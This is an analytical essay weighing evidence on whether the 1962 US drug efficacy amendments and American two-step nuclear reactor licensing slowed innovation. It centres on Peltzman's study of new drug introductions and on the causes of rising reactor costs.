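# Evidence from drug and nuclear regulation on how far safety mandates slow innovation

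## What the drug and nuclear rules required, and how such rules can slow an industry

Most of the evidence on how much safety mandates slow innovation comes from two American cases. In 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. For decades, federal regulators also required each nuclear power plant to get one license before construction and another before operation, while the safety requirements kept changing. Fewer new drugs appeared after 1962, and reactors became far more expensive during the 1970s. Critics of regulation cite both cases, lately to argue against proposals to license AI models. But it is harder to establish whether the rules caused the slowdown, and how much of it, than the order of events suggests.

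### Drug law before and after 1962

Before 1938 an American firm could put a new medicine on sale without asking any federal agency. Then a company sold the drug sulfanilamide in a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died. Ralph Smith, who headed the new-drug branch of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1950s, credits that disaster in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956) with convincing Congress that new drugs needed their own provisions. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) barred anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines until an application containing full reports of safety tests had become "effective".

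Under the statute, an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, and the firm could then start selling, unless the government postponed the date in writing. It could postpone it to the 180th day at the latest. Later accounts therefore differ on how long the FDA had to object. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who reviewed applications from 1960, gives the default of 60 days in recollections that the FDA has published, while the economist Sam Peltzman gives the maximum of 180 in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Kelsey also remembered a prod on the fifty-ninth day, in case somebody was "asleep at the switch".

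The review deadline was looser than it looks, because a reviewer could declare an application incomplete, list the gaps and wait for the firm to try again. This happened with thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, as Vargesson recounts in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015). The American firm William S. Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960. Kelsey had joined the FDA a month earlier and was assigned the application because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She found testimonials where she wanted clinical studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in long-term users, which led her to ask what the drug might do in pregnancy. Merrell had still not resolved her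 concerns when news of the birth defects came from Germany in November 1961, and it withdrew the application the following March.

So the 1938 law, as it stood, kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but some American patients still received it because the Act exempted drugs for investigational use. *Orphans in the Market* notes that firms could distribute these drugs freely to qualified investigators if the label identified them as investigational. Merrell had supplied more than 1,000 physicians and told some of them that they need not bother much with records. Kelsey recalled about seventeen affected births in the United States, roughly half involving drugs obtained abroad. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the number of American victims at twelve.

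Congress was already considering a drug bill on a rather different subject. At hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959, critics alleged that firms patented minor variants of old drugs, promoted them with exaggerated claims, and relied on too little scepticism from physicians, who did not pay for the drugs. Peltzman doubts the bill would have passed without thalidomide.

The U.S. Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, better known as the Kefauver-Harris amendments. They required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its label claims, and defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. The drug did not have to work better than existing treatments. The requirement also applied to drugs from before 1962. In a later Supreme Court opinion, Justice Douglas describes the FDA examining the effectiveness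 of fruit-extract capsules whose applications had gone through in the 1950s.

Congress also gave the FDA control over human trials. Under the amendments and the regulations of 1963, a firm had to submit animal data and a trial plan before testing a drug on people. It also had to keep records and report alarming side effects. Its investigators had to obtain each patient's consent unless they judged this infeasible or against the patient's interests. The FDA could stop or alter a trial at any point.

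The 1938 and 1962 drug laws each set up an approval gate, a rule that forbids release or operation until a regulator is satisfied. Under the 1938 law, an application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act in time. The 1962 law ended automatic approval and gave the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing, though the two sides could agree to take longer. Peltzman describes this as removing the time constraint, which is right in effect, although the law still set a deadline. (The 60-day and 180-day periods in today's Code of Federal Regulations have other meanings. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and a 180-day clock starts after that.)

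Critics find this sequence illogical. The Cato Institute points out that thalidomide worked as a sedative. Its problem was safety, which the FDA had regulated since 1938, yet the main new requirement was proof of efficacy. This is a fair objection to using thalidomide to justify that requirement. It is a much weaker objection to the trial controls, because the drug reached patients in the United States through Merrell's loosely supervised testing.

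### Two licences for every reactor

A drug company needs one approval for a product that it can then make by the million, whereas an American utility needed two approvals for each nuclear plant. As Lochbaum explains in *Nuclear Licensing* (2014), the utility needed a construction permit to build the plant and an operating licence to start it up. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over.

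To get a construction permit, a utility submits a Preliminary Safety Analysis Report, which covers a preliminary design. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2020) describes the steps that follow. NRC staff examine the site, the design and how the plant is expected to behave in hypothetical accidents. An independent advisory committee does its own review. A three-member board then holds a public hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act requires. To get the operating licence, the company files a safety analysis of the final design, which the staff and the committee also review. A hearing is held at this stage only if someone whose interests are affected requests one.

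The trouble with this arrangement was that regulators did not fully resolve the safety questions until the end of the process, as Reuters Events notes in *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*, and by then the utility had a nearly finished plant. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which authorises construction and, once the builder passes agreed inspections and tests, operation. But 98% of operating American plants were licensed through the two-step route, according to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*.

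Requirements could also change after work had begun. A backfit is a new safety requirement applied to a plant already licensed or under construction, and it may change the plant's equipment, design, procedures or operating organisation. The legal definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* is narrower because, for plants with older construction permits, it excludes changes made more than six months before the regulator dockets the application to operate. A count of legal backfits would therefore miss some of the changes that utilities had to make during construction.

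The same regulation now requires the NRC to show that a backfit substantially increases protection and that the gain justifies the cost, but there are large exceptions. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) explains that a federal appeals court threw out the 1985 version of the rule because it was ambiguous about whether cost could count when adequate protection was at stake. The 1988 version, which the court upheld, excludes cost from decisions about adequate protection or compliance with existing requirements. The cost test does not cover backfits from before October 1985, so it did little for the reactors in the main American cost studies, which utilities began building in the 1960s and 1970s.

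### Five routes from a rule to a slowdown

Rules like these can slow an industry by raising the cost of each product, delaying it, forcing rework when requirements change, lowering expected returns so that firms invest less, and keeping some products off the market. The right remedy depends on which of these is happening. Faster reviews, for example, would fix delays but do little about the cost of a clinical trial.

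Researchers usually measure the drug industry's output by counting new chemical entities (NCEs), which are drugs made of a single chemical compound not marketed before. Counting applications would be misleading because, as Smith pointed out, several firms might apply for the same drug, and one firm might apply separately for its pills and its injections. Peltzman adds that NCEs include almost all the important therapeutic advances and cost about three times as much to develop as new combinations of old ingredients.

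If an industry spends B a year on development and each new product costs c, it produces N = B/c products a year. If a rule multiplies the cost of each product by m and the budget stays the same, output falls to N/m, so a multiplier of 2 halves it. In drug data, this appears as lower R&D productivity, meaning fewer new chemical entities (NCEs) per inflation-adjusted dollar of earlier R&D spending. In reactor data, it appears as a higher overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest during construction. Kelsey's recollections give a rough idea of the increase for drugs. She recalled that the thalidomide application ran to four volumes, each about as thick as a big-city phone book, while later applications ran to 150 or 200. She attributed the growth partly to the detail needed to prove safety and efficacy.

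Delay alone reduces introductions only temporarily. If a rule added three years to every project and changed nothing else, introductions would drop for about three years and then return to their old rate, with each product arriving three years later. A decade-long fall therefore needs some further explanation. Dates provide better evidence of delay. They can reveal a drug lag, in which a medicine reaches patients abroad before it reaches Americans, or a longer wait between breaking ground on a power plant and generating power. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), a study by the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, refers to construction times lengthening from about 8 years to over 11. Delay also adds interest charges on an unfinished plant, but overnight cost excludes them.

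A utility that has to meet a new standard partway through building a plant pays for some of the work twice. This rework should push the final cost above the estimate made at the start of construction, with the widest gap for plants that were half built when the requirement changed. A utility that starts building after the change also pays for the stricter standard, but only once. Drug developers face a similar problem when a regulator asks for another study late in the process.

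Safety rules can also stop some projects before they reach a regulator. A company that expects higher costs, later revenue and some chance of refusal will start fewer projects, which will appear in the data as lower research spending or fewer reactor orders, not as refusals. The effect is therefore easy to miss, but also easy to assume without evidence. One of the Cato Institute's writers describes advising drug companies, in closed meetings, to stop work on treatments for brain cancer, melanoma and haemophilia. This is first-hand testimony that firms drop drugs for serious diseases to limit their losses, but it does not show how much of the expense the 1962 amendments had added. Similarly, the NRC counts about 100 plants that entered licensing and never completed it "for various reasons", a group that would include plants abandoned because the utility no longer needed the electricity as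 well as those abandoned because of the rules.

Drug rules could instead raise the returns on new drugs. Peltzman allows that if ineffective drugs had made buyers distrustful, official certification might raise demand for new drugs by more than enough to offset the cost of complying, and companies would then introduce more of them. His evidence, however, points to a fall in introductions.

Rejecting applications is the most visible way a regulator can slow an industry, but evidence from before 1962 suggests that its effect on new drugs was fairly small. By January 1956 the FDA had received 10,350 applications, including those for veterinary medicines. Smith reports that firms withdrew some 500, usually after objections about safety, and that about 1,800 were incomplete. These counts understate the influence of a strict regulator, since firms learn not to submit drugs that will fail. A rule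 that removed only useless drugs would reduce the number of new medicines but leave patients better off, so Peltzman also estimated what the missing drugs had been worth.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot settle the matter

All of these signs could have other causes. Determining a rule's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it (a counterfactual), and the years before the rule are a poor substitute for that estimate.

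By Peltzman's count, introductions of new chemical entities (NCEs) peaked at 63 in 1959 and had fallen to 27 just before the amendments passed. Critics who start from 1959 will therefore describe a much larger fall than defenders who start from 1962. If new drugs became rarer because the easier discoveries had been made, as the research depletion hypothesis holds, the count would have fallen under any law. Testing standards were also rising before Congress acted. Smith wrote in 1956 that companies were investigating new drugs more thoroughly than ever, so they would presumably have done some of the post-1962 testing anyway.

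The effect of regulation is even harder to isolate for reactors. While the rules multiplied, plants grew larger, real interest rates went from negative to high, and utilities differed in how well they managed construction. The Energy Information Administration acknowledges that no direct measure of the "quantity" of regulation exists, so it had to use stand-ins, including the nuclear industry's total capacity. But a larger industry also has more experience, which should lower costs, so the estimate mixes the burden of regulation with the benefit of learning.

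Researchers have tried three ways around the problem. One is to forecast from earlier data. Peltzman fitted a model to the years up to 1962, relating the number of new drugs mainly to the size of the drug market, and projected it forward. He attributes the gap between the projection and the actual number to the amendments. This method accounts for the factors in the model, but his estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962.

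Another way is to compare countries, on the theory that British firms had access to the same science under a different law. But most British new chemical entities came from firms with substantial American sales, so a costly American rule could discourage introductions in Britain too, and Kelsey notes that other countries adopted regulations like the American ones. Both facts would make the American rules look less harmful than they were. Differences in medical practice or prices could distort the result in either direction.

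The remaining approach, better suited to power plants, is to break down the costs. The Energy Information Administration separated overnight costs from those that depend on time, such as financing, and found that overnight costs made up about three quarters of the real increase. Builders were using more labour, materials and equipment per unit of capacity, so cutting interest charges through quicker licensing would have addressed only the smaller part of the increase. The breakdown does not show why builders needed more. One of the strongest predictors of overnight cost was the length of construction, which the agency treats as a proxy for several things it could not measure, including labour productivity, design changes and retrofits required by new rules. Of these, only the retrofits can clearly be attributed to the regulator.

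## Peltzman's study: fewer new drugs after 1962, and what they were worth

American drug companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (NCEs) a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman took these counts from Paul de Haen, a New York firm that recorded drug launches. The average had risen slightly, from 39 in 1951–54 to 43.5 in 1959–62, before dropping to 17 in 1963–66 and 15.3 in 1967–70. Other new products, mostly new combinations of existing ingredients, fell even further, from 298 a year to 94.

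It is harder to establish why the count fell and whether patients lost anything by it. Peltzman concluded that the 1962 amendments caused the whole fall, and that they hurt drug buyers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their purchases would have. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, the 1975 Economic Report to the Congress cited his numbers in urging a thorough overhaul of drug regulation.

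### A forecast from the demand for medicine

Peltzman used demand for medicine to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He treated each drug formula as medical knowledge that never wears out. Companies want a larger stock of formulas when they expect to sell more medicine, and he assumed that they judge the future market from recent prescription sales and spending on doctors. He used figures from about two years earlier because a drug then took roughly two years to go from clinical testing to approval.

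Developing drugs in a hurry is expensive, so companies do not close the whole gap between the stock they want (N*) and the stock they have (N) in a single year. They close a fraction k of it, and the number of new drugs that year is

n = k(N* − N)

Peltzman could not observe N*, but he could replace it with the market figures that he thought determined it. He then fitted the equation to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962:

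n = −2990 + 471.4X + 45.6P − 0.672N

X is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions sold, in millions, and P is the logarithm of inflation-adjusted spending on doctors' services. Both are three-year averages. N is the number of NCEs introduced since 1945. The coefficient on N gives k, which implies that companies closed about two thirds of the gap each year. Prescriptions mattered about ten times as much as spending on doctors. The equation explains 80% of the variation in new drugs over those years, with a typical error of about five drugs.

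In this model, a steady flow of new drugs requires a growing market, because companies eventually fill even a large market if it stops growing. If prescriptions and doctors' services both grow by 5% a year, the coefficients imply a steady flow of a little under 40 new drugs a year. If both stop growing, the flow gradually falls to zero.

Both kept growing after 1962. Peltzman put the later figures into the equation and got an average of 41 new drugs a year, with a gradual recovery from the low point of 1962 but no return to the peak of 1959. Each year he added the predicted drugs to the stock, rather than the smaller number that companies actually introduced. This was cautious because a smaller stock would have left a bigger gap to fill and raised the forecast. Actual introductions still fell short of the forecast by 25 a year, or about 200 drugs over eight years. That is far larger than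 any error in the period he fitted.

Peltzman checked the result by comparing drug categories instead of following the whole market through time. Among 42 categories in 1960–62, the larger and faster-growing ones attracted more new drugs. Applied to the whole market, that relationship implied that introductions in 1948–59 should have averaged 109% of their 1960–62 level, and the actual figure was also 109%. For 1963–70 it implied 106%, but the actual figure was 43%. The relationship explains only 14% of the differences between categories, so the exact match for the earlier years is probably partly luck. Still, the check makes it hard to blame the later fall on weak demand.

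As a second check, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, using counts by William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester. The United States had introduced 1.13 times as many NCEs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% fall implied by his own forecast for the same years. Peltzman thought the 54% figure was too low because the American law also held back British firms. Another possible explanation for the gap is that something else was making new drugs rarer in both countries, an effect that the comparison with Britain would remove. Two years of data from before the law are too few to show which explanation is right.

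### What the forecast leaves out

When the FDA defended the amendments before a Senate subcommittee in 1973, it pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before Congress acted. Peltzman's answer was that his equation already accounts for nearly all of the early decline, from 63 new drugs to 27. The political scientist Seidman notes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that the agency did not comment on this answer.

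Peltzman's equation does match the decline before 1962, but he had fitted it to those years, using 15 observations to estimate four coefficients. Matching a decline after the fact is much easier than predicting one. The years after 1962 were the real test, and the equation's predictions for them were far off. Either a law that transformed the industry or an equation that had never captured what limits drug discovery would produce that pattern.

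Later historical work gives the doubters some support. In *Lost medicines* (2019), Kinch and colleagues listed more than 1,600 medicines from before the amendments, including products sold without a prescription, and the companies behind them. They describe an industry that was already mature and had begun to shrink before the law passed. This makes it less plausible that introductions would have recovered to 41 a year. But it doesn't suggest that they would have fallen to 16 without the law, because the decline began from an exceptional peak, and introductions in 1959–62 still averaged slightly more per year than in 1951–54 or 1955–58.

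The more serious gap is on the supply side, where the equation doesn't account for how hard it is to find a new drug. Peltzman wanted to include the wages of research staff, but he lacked continuous data. The partial data he had suggest that wages were not the problem, since chemists' salaries rose by 50% between 1961 and 1970, about as much as the hourly earnings of drug-industry production workers (53%). He also had no measure of scientific opportunity, so if research opportunities began to run out during the 1960s, his method would attribute the effects to the 1962 amendments.

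A footnote in Peltzman's study suggests that drugs were getting harder to develop well before the 1962 amendments. Before 1960, inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug was rising by 14.8% a year, enough to double every five years. Peltzman extended this trend past 1962 and found that actual spending per drug in 1965–69 was about twice the trend. He therefore estimated that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug. Unlike the forecast of 41 drugs a year, this estimate allows for costs that were already rising.

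Peltzman's two estimates together imply that a doubling of costs is not enough to explain the missing drugs, and that companies must also have cut their research spending to about half of what it would have been without the law. He measured output in NCE equivalents, counting a new combination product as 0.3 of an NCE and a new dosage form as 0.16. In 1963–69 the industry produced about 36 of these units a year at $13.4 million each, or roughly $480 million of research. Without the law, on his figures, it would have produced about 130 units a year at $6.9 million each, or roughly $900 million. Companies may have cut research this much, since costlier drugs are a worse investment, but his equation includes nothing about profits or research budgets that would support this explanation.

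Paperwork also grew both before and after 1962. Seidman repeats a Parke-Davis official's account of what the company had to submit: 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. The 1962 submission, from the year the amendments passed, was already almost thirty times as long as the 1958 one, though these were very different medicines, and a pill for healthy women would need unusual scrutiny under any law.

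The unexplained gap also includes the effect of how officials applied the law. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block heart drugs, and that he distrusted whatever companies told him and believed the market already had enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Its managers then reorganised the division, and approvals resumed under the same statute. Estimates of the amendments' effect in the 1960s therefore partly reflect how particular reviewers applied them.

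In his main text, Peltzman attributes the entire difference between the two periods to the amendments. In the footnote on the drug categories, he attributes it to "extramarket forces, such as the amendments", which is closer to what he had demonstrated. Two other economists raised technical questions about the study at the Senate hearings, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the journal where it had appeared.

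The study is strong evidence that shrinking demand did not cause the fall in new drugs, but much weaker evidence that regulation caused all of it. Finding regulation's share requires measuring research depletion, which later researchers attempted.

### Putting a value on the missing drugs

A drop in the number of new drugs would be beneficial if the missing ones were useless. To find out whether they were, Peltzman used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Someone who would have paid $5 for a medicine and got it for $3 has a surplus of $2. If the demand curve is a straight line, the total surplus is the area of a triangle, which is half the quantity sold times the difference between the actual price and the price at which nobody would buy.

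A doctor who believes exaggerated claims about a drug prescribes too much of it, and patients pay more for the extra prescriptions than they are worth. Congress wanted to prevent this waste. But the amendments also keep good drugs off the market, so buyers lose the surplus they would have gained from those drugs. The amendments help buyers overall if the waste they prevent is greater than the surplus lost.

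Peltzman used demand after launch to separate drugs that were worth buying from those sold on inflated claims. If the claims for a drug had been inflated, he expected demand to fall once doctors had some experience with it, and he allowed four years for this. If demand held up, he took this as a sign that the drug had been worth buying from the start.

Peltzman's data came from a national audit of prescriptions, which sorted drugs into categories by chemistry or by the symptoms they treated. He compared NCEs introduced in 1960–62 with those introduced in 1964–69. In both periods they cost somewhat more than the older drugs in their category, but the later ones won a much smaller share of the category. He could not estimate precisely from these data how sensitive buyers were to price. Running the regression in one direction gave an elasticity of 0.7, and reversing it gave ten times that. He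 used the midpoint of the two sets of coefficients, although he thought the lower elasticity was closer to the truth. Using the lower one would have made the estimated loss larger.

He measured prices as multiples of the price of older drugs in the category, and quantities as shares of the category's prescriptions. For the earlier drugs, demand would have vanished at a price of 1.872, the actual price was 1.199 and the share was 0.1259, so the surplus was

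½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.1259 ≈ 0.042

of the value of sales in those categories. On sales of about $1.2 billion, this comes to $51.9 million a year. The same calculation for the later drugs gives $9.9 million. Each year's new drugs were therefore worth $42 million a year less than before. As those drugs go on being useful, Peltzman treated the loss as permanent and discounted it at 10%, which gives $420 million for every year that the law stayed in force. This was about 8% of drug sales. Leaving out the weights he had put on larger categories would cut the loss by about a third.

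He then looked for waste that would offset the loss and found almost none. The drugs of 1960–62 held 8.3% of the market in their categories both one year and four years after launch, with slightly lower prices at four years. He put the waste in their first year at $0.4 million. After he allowed for this waste and for changes in sales over the four years, the net loss was about $400 million a year, or $330 million if a drug's benefits last only 15 years.

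Peltzman added a smaller cost for lost competition, on the theory that new drugs force down the prices of old ones. The evidence for this is weak. One of his equations implied that 20 fewer new drugs a year would make prices rise 2.5 percentage points faster each year, but price growth slowed after 1962. He instead used a comparison between drug categories, which gave an effect of 0.1 percentage points.

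| Effect on drug buyers per year, as of 1970 | Peltzman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Surplus lost because fewer new drugs appeared | $300–400 million |
| Higher prices from weaker competition | about $50 million |
| Waste avoided, judging by what doctors kept prescribing | close to zero |
| Waste avoided, judging by expert reviews | $139 million, or $56 million if doctors gradually drop bad drugs |

The net loss is equivalent to the 5–10% tax on sales of about $5 billion. Peltzman warned against treating the figures as more than orders of magnitude. Several of his assumptions favoured the law. For example, he assumed that buyers wasted nothing on drugs approved after 1962 and lost nothing when combination products disappeared.

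The loss in surplus, however, is the difference between the two periods. If research depletion caused part of the fall in new drugs, the law did not cause a corresponding part of the $300–400 million loss.

### Whether doctors could tell which drugs worked

The estimate of waste depends on doctors finding out within four years that a drug does not work. Seidman gives reasons to doubt this. The doctor chooses the drug but neither takes it nor pays for it. Without a large controlled experiment, a doctor learns little from experience about whether a treatment works, because many patients get better anyway. The medical literature is too big to read, so doctors rely on the manufacturer. If all this is right, steady sales show only that doctors kept believing in a drug, not that it worked.

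Peltzman anticipated the objection and looked for more expert judges, including hospitals, many of which bought from lists drawn up by specialised committees. A year after launch, the drugs of 1960–62 had a 14.0% share of their categories outside hospitals but only 5.6% inside. This seemed to support regulation, because it suggested that the committees had rejected ineffective drugs. But by the fourth year the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% outside, and Peltzman concluded that hospitals had simply been slower to adopt the drugs. He acknowledged that hospital purchases often reflect the habits of the same doctors who prescribe outside. The similar shares may therefore not be independent evidence of the drugs' value.

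State welfare programmes also kept lists of the drugs they would pay for. If the amendments had screened out bad drugs, later drugs should have been more likely to be listed. Illinois listed 31% of the NCEs from 1946–62 and 27% of those from 1964–70. California's figures for the same periods were 43% and 29%. Committees may have been slow to add the newest drugs, but leaving out the most recent years hardly changed the result.

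Peltzman got a different result from the evaluations the American Medical Association published in 1971, which he searched for any suggestion that a drug might not work. Of 80 NCEs from 1960–62, he classed eight as ineffective or unproven, and another eight as inferior to other drugs or no better than something cheaper. Of 94 from 1964–70, the figures were two and seven. The share that was ineffective or unproven therefore fell from 10% to about 2%. By his test, a difference this large across the three groups had about a 7% chance of arising by luck, and he declined to accept that the law had made new drugs more reliable.

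He relied instead on the dollar value of the waste, which he pessimistically estimated at $17.3 million a year for the earlier drugs and $3.4 million for the later ones, about a third of the surplus in both cases. From this he argued that the law had cut good and bad drugs alike, much as "an arbitrary marketing quota" would have. That seems too strong, because the later dollar figure is based on nine drugs and the simple count suggests that the law did screen out unproven ones. His broader conclusion holds either way, because eliminating all the waste before 1962 would not have made up for the surplus he estimated was lost.

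Peltzman also found that doctors learned from experience to some extent. The 16 doubtful drugs from before the law lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year, while new drugs in general held steady. This is good evidence against the view that doctors would keep prescribing doubtful drugs indefinitely. Yet at that rate a doubtful drug still had about two thirds of its original share after four years, when he assumed its true value was known. The sales data must therefore understate the waste, though probably not by enough to overturn the result.

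### The review of drugs approved before 1962

A much larger test came from applying the efficacy requirement to older drugs. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to make the initial assessments of the drugs approved since 1938 on safety alone. The Academy's *Organized Collections* dates the start of the work to April 1966, and *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes 180 specialists working in 30 panels. The panels covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses.

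By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of these products effective for at least one use, according to figures quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. Roughly a third had not been found effective for any use, though some may still have been awaiting a decision. That share is far higher than the one in ten that Peltzman found among new chemical entities, and it appears at first to vindicate Kefauver.

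The two figures measure different things. Peltzman's sample contained only NCEs, while the review also included combination products. These made up most launches before 1962, and the American Medical Association criticised them heavily, arguing that typically only one ingredient acted on a given symptom. The review also counted products rather than sales, so a useless pill with few buyers counted as much as a popular one. And a product failed if it lacked substantial evidence that it worked, even if nobody had shown that it didn't. Together, the figures suggest that unproven drugs were common before 1962 but concentrated among the less original products. Much of the fall in combinations may have done patients little harm, so it is the fall in NCEs that needs justifying.

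Peltzman's account covers only new drugs, so it also omits the benefits of the review. He mentioned the review in a footnote, but it had barely begun to take products off the market by 1970, when his data end. If the review saved patients from paying for old medicines that did not work, that gain should count as a benefit of the law.

The review was slow, however, and had other drawbacks. A product may stay on sale while its case is open, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The agency issued a final decision on a group of oestrogen-androgen tablets as recently as May 2026, and a few cases remain open. Kinch and colleagues found that 880 of the older medicines on their list are no longer accessible. They give no single reason, but think some of the lost medicines could be useful starting points for new treatments.

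### Important drugs and marginal ones

The FDA's main defence in 1973 was that Peltzman should have counted only "truly important, significant, and unique" drugs. It told the Senate subcommittee that the number of these had stayed fairly stable for 22 years, which would mean the amendments had removed only marginal products. Peltzman replied that the agency's criteria were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a statistically significant shift. Seidman reports both positions without settling the matter. The FDA's list is not strong evidence by itself, because the agency was grading drugs while defending its own record.

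Sales are a less subjective but crude measure of importance. Peltzman looked at the NCEs that won at least 1% of a sizeable category. A year after launch, such drugs accounted for 1.58% of all prescriptions before the law and 0.57% after it, a fall of 64%. On these figures, the successful drugs declined about as much as the rest.

But his sample excluded diuretics and oral contraceptives because they were so new that there were no older drugs to compare them with. Including them, the share fell from 1.77% to 1.18%, a drop of only a third, so excluding these two well-known categories made a large difference. Peltzman answered that the later diuretics and contraceptives came mostly in the first few years after 1962 and were spin-offs from earlier discoveries, and that the average for 1967–70 was only 0.36% even with them included. The late-1960s figure is his best reply to the FDA. It also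 fits the research depletion hypothesis, which predicts that the industry would be relying on old breakthroughs.

After the law, companies introduced drugs for bigger markets. The average category that gained an important NCE accounted for 1.8% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5% after it. A fixed cost of testing would have this effect, because a company can spread it over more patients when the disease is common. If so, some of the missing drugs were commercially marginal because they treated uncommon diseases, but they may have mattered enormously to the few patients who needed them.

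Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman declined, saying he was not a pharmacologist, and Nelson told him he had no case. In Seidman's account, the two men were arguing about different things. Peltzman's estimate depended as much on drugs that were never developed, which nobody could name, as on drugs sold abroad. This makes the estimate hard to refute, which is a weakness as well as a defence. Drugs sold abroad can at least be examined, and the FDA softened its position on them in 1974. The head of its Bureau of Drugs conceded that some offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety and convenience, but rejected calls to repeal the amendments.

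Present-day critics claim much more than Peltzman's numbers show. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an article in which Charles Hooper and David Henderson blame the amendments for "six decades of lost lives". Peltzman's main estimate measures the money value of ordinary new drugs, not deaths. He analysed medical disasters and major breakthroughs separately, and Seidman summarises the result as highly speculative. Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the amendments had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor held back any extraordinary advance. He also believed that the new procedures were too cautious, and that patients would probably gain from faster breakthroughs even at a higher risk of another thalidomide. That argument concerns the future balance of risks and does not establish that the law had already caused a great many deaths.

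### Knowledge that companies would not have produced

The best general argument for the amendments is that they made companies produce information that the market would not have supplied, for reasons Peltzman himself explained. A private laboratory that tested new drugs and sold the results would struggle to make money, because the results would soon reach people who had not paid. If it charged manufacturers instead, doctors would have reason to distrust it. So too little independent testing takes place, and a law that requires it could leave everyone better off.

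Seidman adds that companies have strong reason to provide information but less reason to make it complete, because neither doctors nor patients can check it quickly. He cites testimony that drug firms made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where rules were looser, than in the United States. This is better evidence than a general distrust of drug companies because it compares how manufacturers behaved under two sets of rules.

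Peltzman thought his data ruled out a large benefit of this kind. If doctors had valued the FDA's assurance, they would have been more willing to try new drugs after 1962. Instead, the average NCE share of a category in the year after launch fell from 10.7% to 6.4%, with no significant change in relative price. He concluded that doctors had lost more useful information than they had gained, partly because the law restricted what companies could claim and partly because doctors learn nothing from drugs that never reach the market.

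The test is fair for new drugs, but it measures the value of information by how much doctors buy. A trial that shows a drug to be useful for one condition and useless for three others would reduce its sales even though doctors would be using it better. Peltzman acknowledged that lower initial demand could mean either that doctors had lost good information or that they had stopped believing bad information. He relied on the four-year comparison to decide between them, which again raises the question of whether doctors learn from experience. He also counted only the money wasted on ineffective drugs, not the harm to patients who took them when an effective drug was available.

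A strong case for compulsory testing does not by itself justify requiring approval before sale, because companies could have to run the trials while some patients already had access to the drug. Wardell proposed releasing new drugs earlier to doctors and institutions equipped to monitor them. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced a bill under which a drug reasonably established as safe could go to approved doctors while evidence of its effectiveness accumulated. Seidman suspected that this would only shift the dispute to different decisions, because somebody would still have to judge how much risk each new drug was worth.

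## How much the 1962 amendments raised the cost of each new drug

Lewis Sarett, an industry researcher, estimated that developing a new chemical entity (NCE) cost about $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. The share of compounds entering human trials that became products also fell, from about one in three in the 1950s to fewer than one in ten after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas cite both changes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) and ask how much of the extra cost came from the law. Peltzman's forecast covered only the demand for drugs, so it could not measure this.

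Studies of the supply side measure R&D productivity as N/E. N is the number of new chemical entities (NCEs) that a country's industry discovers and introduces in a year. E is average inflation-adjusted research spending four to six years earlier, which allows time for development. The inverse, E/N, is the cost per new drug, so if productivity halves, cost doubles. One advantage of this ratio is that weak demand, which may shrink research budgets and therefore the number of new drugs, would not obviously make each research dollar less productive.

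### Four explanations for costlier drugs

Regulation is the obvious explanation, since the amendments required more tests and gave the FDA control over human trials. The main alternative is that research opportunities had been depleted. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, told a Senate subcommittee that doctors already had antibiotics, diuretics, tranquillisers and many other drugs that were unknown a generation earlier, and that many of these groups were crowded with similar products. He added that introductions had also declined in Britain, France and West Germany. Sceptics of this view replied that heavy government spending on basic medical research should have been opening up new opportunities. They could also cite the foreword to Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), which reports that American introductions fell from a little under half the worldwide rate before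 1962 to little more than a fifth in the following decade.

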